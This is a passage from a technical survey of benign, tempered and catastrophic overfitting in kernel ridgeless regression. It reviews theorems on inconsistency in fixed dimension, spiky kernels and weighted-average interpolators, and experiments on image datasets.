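Rakhlin and Zhai's theorem concerns the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions. It assumes that the inputs lie in a ball with a density bounded above and below, that the target is smooth and not identically zero, and that the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With probability approaching 1, the excess risk then stays above a positive constant for every bandwidth, including one chosen after seeing the data.

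The proof needs two arguments to cover every bandwidth. If the kernel is at least about as wide as the distance between neighbours, the fit is too smooth, as described above. If the kernel is much narrower, the fit drops towards zero between training inputs, and its mean square stays below about two thirds of the target's, so it misses part of the signal. Rakhlin and Zhai show that the two ranges overlap, so every bandwidth has at least one of these problems.

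As Li and colleagues describe it, Buchholz (2022) extended the result to all dimensions and to Sobolev spaces with

d/2 < s < 3d/4.

In terms of the kernel exponent, this range is 1 < p < 3/2, which includes the Laplace kernel only for d ≥ 3. Karhadkar and colleagues have the same upper limit when r = 2, probably because of very close pairs of inputs. The bump at an input whose nearest neighbour is at distance δ has a squared norm of order δ^(-(2s−d)). The variance of this squared norm is finite only if s < 3d/4, so its average is hard to control for larger s. Rakhlin and Zhai's estimates also rely on a variance that is finite only for d ≥ 3, although their theorem includes d = 1. In one dimension, the noise error can be calculated directly. For large n, the Laplace fit with a fixed bandwidth is close to linear interpolation, and its noise error is about 2σ²/3.

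According to the formula, smoother kernels should do worse, so the upper limit on s comes from the method of proof. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller et al., 2023) removes this limit for inner-product kernels on the sphere, proving that the expected excess risk stays above a constant times σ² for every s > d/2. The result covers ReLU neural tangent kernels. It also covers fits with a ridge of up to order nλ_n, which is too weak to raise the threshold ν much above the n-th eigenvalue.

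Haas and colleagues also prove a theorem about functions that fit only part of the noise. For s < 3d/4, such a function is inconsistent if its training error is a fixed fraction below σ² and its norm is at most a constant times that of the interpolating fit. Stopping gradient descent early or adding a ridge helps only if it brings the training error back up to about σ².

Li and colleagues cover a wider class of kernels but prove less. They require a power law for the eigenvalues, a continuity condition on the kernel and a condition that prevents the eigenfunctions from being too large at any input. For every ε > 0, the expected excess risk given the inputs is then at least

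c·σ²·n^(-ε)

with high probability once n is large enough. This does not prove inconsistency, because the required n depends on ε. An error that falls like 1/ln n satisfies the bound for every ε and still goes to zero. The bound does exclude any power-law rate of convergence.

The missing factor comes from the proof. Adding a ridge can only lower the variance, so the variance with a ridge is a lower bound for the variance without one. With a ridge of nλ in the kernel matrix, the variance is of order σ²·λ^(-1/p)/n, which would be constant at λ = n^(-p). Li and colleagues can prove this estimate only when λ exceeds n^(-p) by a factor of an arbitrarily small power of n.

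Noise keeps the error up, not the fixed dimension alone. In *On the Asymptotic Learning Curves of Kernel Ridge Regression under Power-law Decay*, Li, Zhang and Lin (2023) also prove that, under similar conditions, ridgeless regression on noise-free labels reaches the best possible rate, up to arbitrarily small powers of n, for targets in the RKHS that are not too smooth (p < q ≤ 2p in the earlier notation).

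### An exact calculation on a grid

*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit) places the inputs on an evenly spaced grid. For d = 1 the grid lies on a circle, and the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are waves, with an eigenvalue λ_k for each whole-number frequency k.

On a grid of n points, waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of n take identical values. The data cannot separate them, so the fit divides the signal and noise at each group of frequencies in proportion to the eigenvalues. The variance is exactly

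V = (σ²/n)·Σ_i (Σ_m λ_(i+mn)²)/(Σ_m λ_(i+mn))²,

where i runs over n consecutive frequencies and m over all integers. Each ratio is 1 if one eigenvalue dominates its group, and 1/M if the group has M equal eigenvalues. As with the effective rank R_k, noise does little harm only when many comparable directions share it.

For the Laplace kernel with a fixed bandwidth, λ_k falls like 1/k² and the average ratio tends to 2/3 as n grows, so V tends to 2σ²/3. For the Gaussian kernel, one eigenvalue dominates almost every group, so V tends to σ². No ratio can exceed 1, so on a grid V is at most σ² for any kernel. The divergence predicted for the Gaussian kernel can therefore occur only with irregularly spaced inputs, and results on a grid cannot distinguish tempered from catastrophic overfitting.

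A narrower kernel has a flatter spectrum, which puts more comparable eigenvalues in each group and lowers V. However, the fit also spreads the signal over the frequencies in a group. If the target is a single slow wave, the fit is a mixture of that wave and many fast ones, which looks like a row of spikes. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels, if the target is non-zero and has a square-integrable derivative, no bandwidth makes both errors vanish. They extend this to grids in any fixed dimension. Their lower bounds on the noise error shrink exponentially with d, much faster than 1/d, so they give little information about its actual size in high dimension.

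### Tuning the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth

Practitioners usually choose a smaller bandwidth when they have more data. Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, ask whether this keeps the Gaussian kernel's error from diverging. They draw n inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, where neighbours are typically n^(-1/(d−1)) apart, and compare the fit with a predictor that always outputs zero.

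| Bandwidth relative to the distance between neighbours | Limit of the test error | Compared with predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| much smaller | finite | no better |
| comparable | finite, above σ² | worse if the noise is large enough |
| much larger | infinite | worse |

Tuning the bandwidth can turn catastrophic overfitting into tempered overfitting, but it cannot make the error vanish. When the bandwidth is comparable to the distance between neighbours and the noise is weak, it is still unknown whether the fit can achieve a lower error than predicting zero.

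These results assume that replacing the kernel's eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian variables leaves the expected test error unchanged. Medvedev and colleagues prove their theorems for the resulting formula and support the assumption with earlier experiments on the Gaussian kernel. The inconsistency proofs in the previous sections do not use this assumption.

### A kernel with a narrow spike

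Changing the shape of the kernel can achieve what changing its bandwidth cannot. Haas and colleagues add a second, very narrow kernel to an ordinary one:

K(x, x') = K_smooth(x, x') + ρ·K_spike((x − x')/b).

Both parts can be Laplace kernels. If the width b is much smaller than the distance between any two training inputs, the spike adds ρ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. The result is close to a ridge fit with the smooth kernel and ridge ρ, plus a spike at each training input. This resembles the implicit ridge in high dimension, but here the ridge comes from the kernel's design and works for any d. At about the same time, Beaglehole and colleagues tried a similar kernel in a small simulation but did not prove a theorem about it.

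In a region of volume 1, the spike also adds roughly b^(-d) eigenvalues of size about ρ·b^d, which sum to about ρ. They form a flat tail like the one in the benign example with exponential decay. The eigenvalues resume their power law only beyond this tail, so p is still 1 + 1/d for each fixed kernel, but the sample never reaches that part of the spectrum because b shrinks as n grows. The two Laplace kernels and their sum have the same functions in their RKHS, with different norms.

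In the consistency theorem, the width of a Laplace spike must be at most of order n^(-(2+a)/d)/ln n, for some a > 0. The closest pair among n inputs is typically n^(-2/d) apart, so even these two spikes do not overlap. The ridge parameter ρ_n must go to zero slowly enough that n·ρ_n⁴ diverges. (In their version of ridge regression, the kernel matrix contains nρ_n, so the matching spike has height nρ_n. The printed definition has only ρ_n, which for a Laplace kernel in five or more dimensions could leave the ridge too weak to remove the noise.)

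With a suitable ridge, the spiky fit reaches the same rate as ordinary ridge regression for Sobolev targets, up to a factor of ln²n. This rate is the best possible for targets smoother than order d/2. Interpolation then adds almost nothing to the mean squared error, but it doesn't improve on ridge regression.

The spikes have very large derivatives. With n = 10,000 inputs in a unit square, neighbours are typically about 0.01 apart, so an ordinary interpolating fit has slopes of order 100σ. The theorem requires a spike width of about 0.000005, giving slopes of order 200,000σ at the training inputs. In ten dimensions the same formula allows a width of about 0.008, and the slopes drop to about 130σ. Such narrow spikes simplify the proof, but the error vanishes as long as their total volume goes to zero.

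*Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) proves that with a bounded kernel, the smallest-norm interpolating fit is always inconsistent in certain norms slightly stronger than the mean square. For Sobolev kernels, these norms also measure a fractional derivative. Interpolating noisy labels is therefore unsuitable when the slope of the fitted function matters as well as its values.

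Haas and colleagues also translate the spike into a neural network, as a small, fast oscillation added to the activation function. They trained networks with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points from a circle, using either ReLU or ReLU plus a sine wave of amplitude 0.014 and frequency 100. Both networks fitted all the labels. The one with the oscillation had close to the best possible test error, while the ordinary ReLU network's test error rose as it fitted the noise. Haas and colleagues leave open how to design such activation functions for larger architectures and data sets.

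### Interpolating with weighted averages

Other interpolation rules are consistent in fixed dimension without a kernel that changes with n. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts a weighted average of the labels,

f̂(x) = Σ_i w(x − x_i)·y_i / Σ_i w(x − x_i).

If the weight w becomes infinite at zero, the average equals y_i at x_i, so the rule interpolates. The smoothing rule that Mallinar and colleagues classify as benign uses the Hilbert kernel, w(u) = ‖u‖^(-d).

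This power gives every distance scale equal influence. The number of scales between the nearest neighbour and the edge of the data is roughly proportional to ln n, so the nearest label typically receives only a fraction of order 1/ln n of the total weight, and the noise averages out very slowly as n grows. If the weights fall off faster with distance, the nearest labels keep a fixed share of the total and their noise stays in the prediction. Weights that fall off more slowly average over distant inputs and blur the target. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies this family of weights. In Karhadkar and colleagues' summary, it finds that overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic, depending on how local the weights are.

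These estimators don't contradict the inconsistency proofs, because they don't minimise an RKHS norm. A function that is infinite at zero cannot be a reproducing kernel, since K(x, x) must be finite. Their weights also depend only on the inputs' distances from x, without inverting a kernel matrix.

### How slowly the dimension can grow

Between a fixed dimension and the polynomial regime n ≈ d^κ lie dimensions that grow more slowly than any power of n. Medvedev and colleagues study these for kernels on the sphere, again assuming Gaussian features. Let L be the number of spherical harmonics in all the degrees that fit completely below n, and let U be the number after adding the next degree. They show that the factor E_0, which multiplies the noise variance in the test error, satisfies

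E_0 ≤ 1/[(1 − L/n)(1 − n/U)].

Noise therefore does little harm when n lies in a wide gap between L and U. If d = log₂ n, there is no such gap, because near n = 2^d each further degree multiplies the number of harmonics by only about four, so L stays a fixed fraction of n. Medvedev and colleagues prove that a class of inner-product kernels is inconsistent in this case.

If instead d = exp(√(ln n)), the gaps can widen without limit. Here n = d^κ with κ = ln d, so the exponent κ grows slowly, and the fit can eventually learn polynomials of every fixed degree. Benign overfitting has been proved for the Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth along a particular sequence, in which log₂ n = (log₂ d)².

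The sample sizes in the sequence soon exceed those of real data sets. The first three pairs are d = 4 with n = 16, d = 16 with n = 65,536, and d = 256 with n of about 2 × 10^19. Counting the harmonics supports the benign limit, but not the explicit rate that Medvedev and colleagues give. At d = 16 and bandwidth 1, that rate would keep the noise error below 0.2σ², while the effective-ridge formula gives about 1.2σ². There are 69,768 harmonics up to degree six, so n = 65,536 is close to a variance peak. This pair also satisfies d = log₂ n, so it belongs to both the inconsistent sequence and the benign one.

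## Tests on image data and with added label noise

Images have a fixed dimension, strongly unequal variances and no known noise level, so none of the limits above describes them exactly. In 2018, Liang and Rakhlin tested ridgeless regression on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with d = 784 pixels per image. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they labelled one digit +1 and the other −1, then fitted the regression to about 10,000 images using the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x−x'‖²/d). They divided the squared error on separate test images by the variance of the test labels, so always predicting the average label would score 100%.

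Of the ridges 0, 0.1 and 1, a ridge of 0 gave the lowest error for all 45 pairs. On a finer grid of nine values from 0 to 1.28, it was best for all but one pair. The table shows two easy pairs and two hard ones.

| Digits | No ridge | Ridge 0.1 | Ridge 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1.1% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 1 and 9 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 3 and 5 | 6.8% | 10.1% | 17.6% |
| 4 and 9 | 10.2% | 11.6% | 18.1% |

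The smallest positive ridge on the grid, 0.01, is fairly large for this kernel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average variance per pixel is about 0.07, and El Karoui's formula gives an implicit ridge of about 0.008. Adding 0.01 more than doubles it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a much smaller ridge or a negative one would help. It is plausible that a negative ridge would, because the error was still falling as the ridge decreased to zero.

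Liang and Rakhlin plotted the eigenvalues of the sample covariance and of the kernel matrix for five of the pairs. They fitted no exponents, but both sets of eigenvalues fall quickly on a logarithmic scale, and they took this as support for their theory. In their bound, however, faster decay of the input covariance's eigenvalues lowers the bias and raises the variance, so fast decay can explain the low error only if the labels contain little noise.

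### Clean labels are a weak test

MNIST has very little label noise. Belkin and colleagues cite a test error below 0.3% for the best ten-class classifiers of the time, so at most a few labels in a thousand can be unpredictable. If 0.3% of the ±1 labels were flipped at random, the noise variance σ² would be 4 × 0.003 × 0.997, or about 0.012. If fitting this noise added σ² to the error, as the formula predicts for a kernel exponent of 2, it would account for only about 1.2 percentage points of the errors in the table.

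The low errors therefore mostly show that the bias is small. They are compatible with both tempered and benign overfitting, and distinguishing the two requires noisier labels.

### Kernel classifiers trained on partly random labels

Belkin and colleagues had added noise in the same year by replacing a fraction ε of the labels with random ones. With k classes, a classifier that errs on a fraction c of the original labels then errs on a fraction

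ε(k−1)/k + (1−ε)c

of the noisy ones. They compared interpolating kernel classifiers with the lowest possible value of this expression, the Bayes error.

On MNIST and TIMIT, a set of speech recordings with 48 classes of sounds, adding label noise raised the test error by no more than the noise itself would explain. A synthetic problem with 50-dimensional inputs and overlapping classes had a Bayes error of 15.9% before label noise was added, and the interpolating classifier stayed within 5% of the optimum. Even when 80% of the labels were random, the classifiers did clearly better than chance on this problem and on MNIST.

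These results look near-optimal partly because the test labels contain the same noise. With ten classes and ε = 0.8, a perfect classifier has an error of 72%, and random guessing has an error of 90%. A classifier that misidentifies 30% of the digits would have an error of 78% on these noisy labels, which still looks close to the optimum.

A classifier can also be close to optimal while its squared error is well above the minimum, because only the sign or the largest output determines the predicted class. With two balanced classes labeled ±1 and 10% of the labels random, the best prediction is ±0.9 and the noise variance σ² is 0.19. If interpolation adds a variance of σ² and the resulting errors are roughly Gaussian, they change the sign of only about 2% of the predictions. An added variance of 0.1σ² would change almost none.

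The experiments do rule out a simple explanation based on the norm. In a synthetic problem with well-separated classes, 1% label noise increased the norm of the fit more than tenfold, while the test error stayed close to the Bayes error. Belkin and colleagues also prove that, for a Gaussian kernel in fixed dimension, any function that fits noisy labels with a fixed margin has a norm of at least

A·exp(B·n^(1/d)),

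with positive constants A and B. This eventually exceeds every power of n, so error bounds that grow like a power of the norm become useless. For MNIST, though, n^(1/d) is only 1.01 at n = 10,000, so the evidence there comes from the measured norms and not from the theorem.

Belkin and colleagues also counted how many passes through the data an accelerated form of gradient descent needed to classify every training example correctly. The SVHN dataset in the next table consists of photographs of house numbers.

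| Data | Laplace, true labels | Laplace, random labels | Gaussian, true labels | Gaussian, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
| SVHN | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

The contrast arises because gradient descent converges slowly in directions with small eigenvalues, and the Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues decay much faster than the Laplace kernel's. Yet the two kernels had similar test errors, with and without added noise. Either the samples were too small or classification error was too insensitive to reveal the predicted difference between tempered and catastrophic overfitting.

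### Laplace and Gaussian kernels on pure noise

In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues looked for the difference in squared error. They drew inputs uniformly from a sphere and used pure Gaussian noise of variance 1 as labels, so the target is zero and the squared error on clean test labels is the excess risk. They took the median of 100 runs for each setting.

All three predicted kinds of overfitting appeared. The error of the Gaussian kernel with a ridge of 0.1 fell towards zero as n grew. Without a ridge, the Laplace kernel's error levelled off and the Gaussian kernel's error eventually rose. The Laplace error fell roughly as 1/d with the dimension d, but Mallinar and colleagues could not tell whether the constant was 1 or smaller. The exact one-dimensional value of 2σ²/3 suggests it is smaller.

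In higher dimensions, the Gaussian kernel's error started to rise only at larger sample sizes. On a 1,000-dimensional sphere, it had not started to rise at a million samples. Mallinar and colleagues use this to explain why the Gaussian kernel did not look catastrophic on ten-class MNIST with wrong training labels. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, and its input dimension is larger than in any experiment where they saw the error rise. This also fits the similar test errors that Belkin and colleagues found for the two kernels.

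### A Wide ResNet with flipped labels

Mallinar and colleagues then tested a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with 28 layers and many channels per layer. Its task was to distinguish four kinds of animals from four kinds of vehicles in CIFAR-10, with at most 40,000 training images. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, trained the network until it fitted them, and measured its error on clean test labels, averaged over three runs.

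As the training set grew, the error approached roughly the share of flipped labels, so flipping 20% of the labels left an error of about 20%. Predicting the label of the nearest training example gives the same error in the limit of a large training set, because the share of those labels that are wrong equals the flip rate. Mallinar and colleagues classify the network's overfitting as tempered. They found similar behaviour with ten classes and with a different convolutional network on another image set.

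The kernel formulas don't explain the straight line. With 20% of ±1 labels flipped, the best prediction is ±0.6 and the noise variance σ² is 0.64. For the Laplace kernel in ten dimensions, the predicted variance of the fit is 0.1σ². If the errors were Gaussian, a fit with that variance would get the sign wrong for only about 1% of inputs. The variance would have to be close to σ² for that figure to reach 20%. The ResNet is also not a kernel method, since its features change during training, so its tempered overfitting is similar to the kernel result but doesn't confirm it.

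Mallinar and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on a very simple target, the constant 1 on a sphere in ten dimensions. When a small share of the labels was flipped, the interpolating network still made errors, even with 360,000 training examples.

Stopping training early helped. On a two-class version of SVHN, the error of early-stopped ResNets approached zero as the sample grew, even with substantial label noise. In a regression task with a constant target and noise of variance 1, a smaller network quickly came close to the best possible test error. Once its training error fell below the noise variance, further training raised its test error.

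### Predicting learning curves from the covariance

The experiments from 2018 and 2022 tested whether the outcome matched a predicted kind of overfitting. In October 2025, Karkada and colleagues attempted the harder task of predicting the test error itself on real images at each sample size, without using eigenvalues computed from a kernel matrix.

They begin by measuring the covariance of the images, which gives the principal directions and their variances s_j. Next they replace the kernel with a function of the inner product that agrees with it on a sphere of radius r, where r² = Tr(Σ). For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x−x'‖²/(2w²)) with bandwidth w, this function is

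exp(−r²/w²)·exp(⟨x, x'⟩/w²).

They then treat the images as if they were Gaussian, so the earlier product formula gives the kernel eigenvalues. For the Gaussian kernel they are

λ_β ≈ exp(−r²/w²)·Π_j (s_j/w²)^(β_j).

Hermite polynomials in the rescaled principal coordinates stand in for the eigenfunctions.

The target's coefficients come from 80,000 labelled images and up to 30,000 Hermite polynomials. For exactly Gaussian inputs, the average product of a polynomial and the labels would give its coefficient. On real images the polynomials are correlated, so this method counts some of the target's variance more than once. Karkada and colleagues therefore go through the polynomials in order of increasing degree and subtract from each one the part that earlier polynomials explain. They treat any remaining label variance as noise. The coefficients don't depend on the kernel, so the same measurement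 can be used for many kernels.

The last step is to insert the eigenvalues and coefficients into the effective-ridge formula for the test error. For kernels whose eigenvalues decay slowly, the sum of the omitted eigenvalues is added to the ridge.

### How close the predictions come

Karkada and colleagues tested the method on SVHN, on a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-5m, a set of over 5 million artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10. The tasks included distinguishing vehicles from animals, even digits from odd ones, and prime digits from composite ones. They repeated the kernel fits up to 50 times, with 5,000 fresh test images each time. The predicted curves in their plots follow the measured ones closely, but the researchers give no overall figure for the gap. They also predicted, including the constant factors, how many ImageNet images a kernel needs to learn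 individual polynomials to a squared error of 0.5.

Replacing the measured covariance with equal variances made the predictions much worse, so unequal input variances strongly affect the error on real images, as the theory for power-law inputs suggests. The close match also supports using the effective-ridge formula for kernels on real images, even though their features are not independent.

The measured covariances also weaken the explanation that Liang and Rakhlin gave for their digit results. Each CIFAR-5m image has 3,072 numbers, but the participation ratio is only about 9, so the inner product of two independent images has a standard deviation of about a third of their typical squared length. Such images are far from orthogonal, so a linear kernel plus a common ridge describes a nonlinear kernel on them poorly.

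The predicted eigenvalues λ also indicated the order in which neural networks learned Hermite polynomials. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks, outside the regime where such networks reduce to kernels, to fit single Hermite polynomials of Gaussian inputs and of CIFAR-5m images. The training time was roughly proportional to λ^(-1/2), whereas in the kernel regime it is proportional to 1/λ.

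### Where the predictions fail

The approximation requires the features of each degree to have much smaller eigenvalues than those of the degree below. For the Gaussian kernel, this requires s_1/w² to be well below 1. In a test on synthetic inputs with s_1 ≈ 0.83, the predictions failed once w fell to about 1, because high-degree features then had eigenvalues as large as those of low-degree features.

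The Laplace kernel and the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network also need inputs that lie close to a sphere. Karkada and colleagues found that a participation ratio of about 20 is usually enough for the Laplace kernel. They partly equalised the variances of the images and rescaled each image to the same length, which raised the ratio to about 21 for SVHN and 40 for ImageNet. Without the rescaling, predictions for the Laplace kernel on real targets were poor. The Gaussian kernel worked at ratios of 7 to 9.

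For the Laplace kernel, the largest predicted eigenvalue of each degree falls until the degree reaches about Tr(Σ)/s_1, then grows without limit. Karkada and colleagues avoid this growth by stopping at a degree between 5 and 10, which works in practice but is unproven.

The inputs must also be close enough to Gaussian. In a comparison of four data sets, the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions were most accurate for CIFAR-10, followed by SVHN, MNIST and a table of mushroom characteristics. The leading principal coordinates became less Gaussian in the same order. The approximation is therefore less reliable on MNIST, the data set that Liang and Rakhlin used, than on more complex images.

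### How much of this applies without a ridge

Karkada and colleagues used a ridge of 0.001 in all their kernel fits. Whether this is negligible depends on the kernel. For the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x−x'‖/w) with w = 4√2 and images of length 1, features of degree above ten alone have a total variance of about 0.04. These features act as an implicit ridge about 40 times larger than the explicit one, so the results should also hold for the ridgeless fit.

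For the Gaussian kernel with w = 10, all features of degree two and above have a total variance of only about 0.00005. The explicit ridge is 20 times larger and dominates, so the learning curves for this kernel test the formulas for ridge regression, not for interpolation.

The image labels also had no added noise, so the curves test the noise term only indirectly, through the unlearned part of the target, which acts like label noise.
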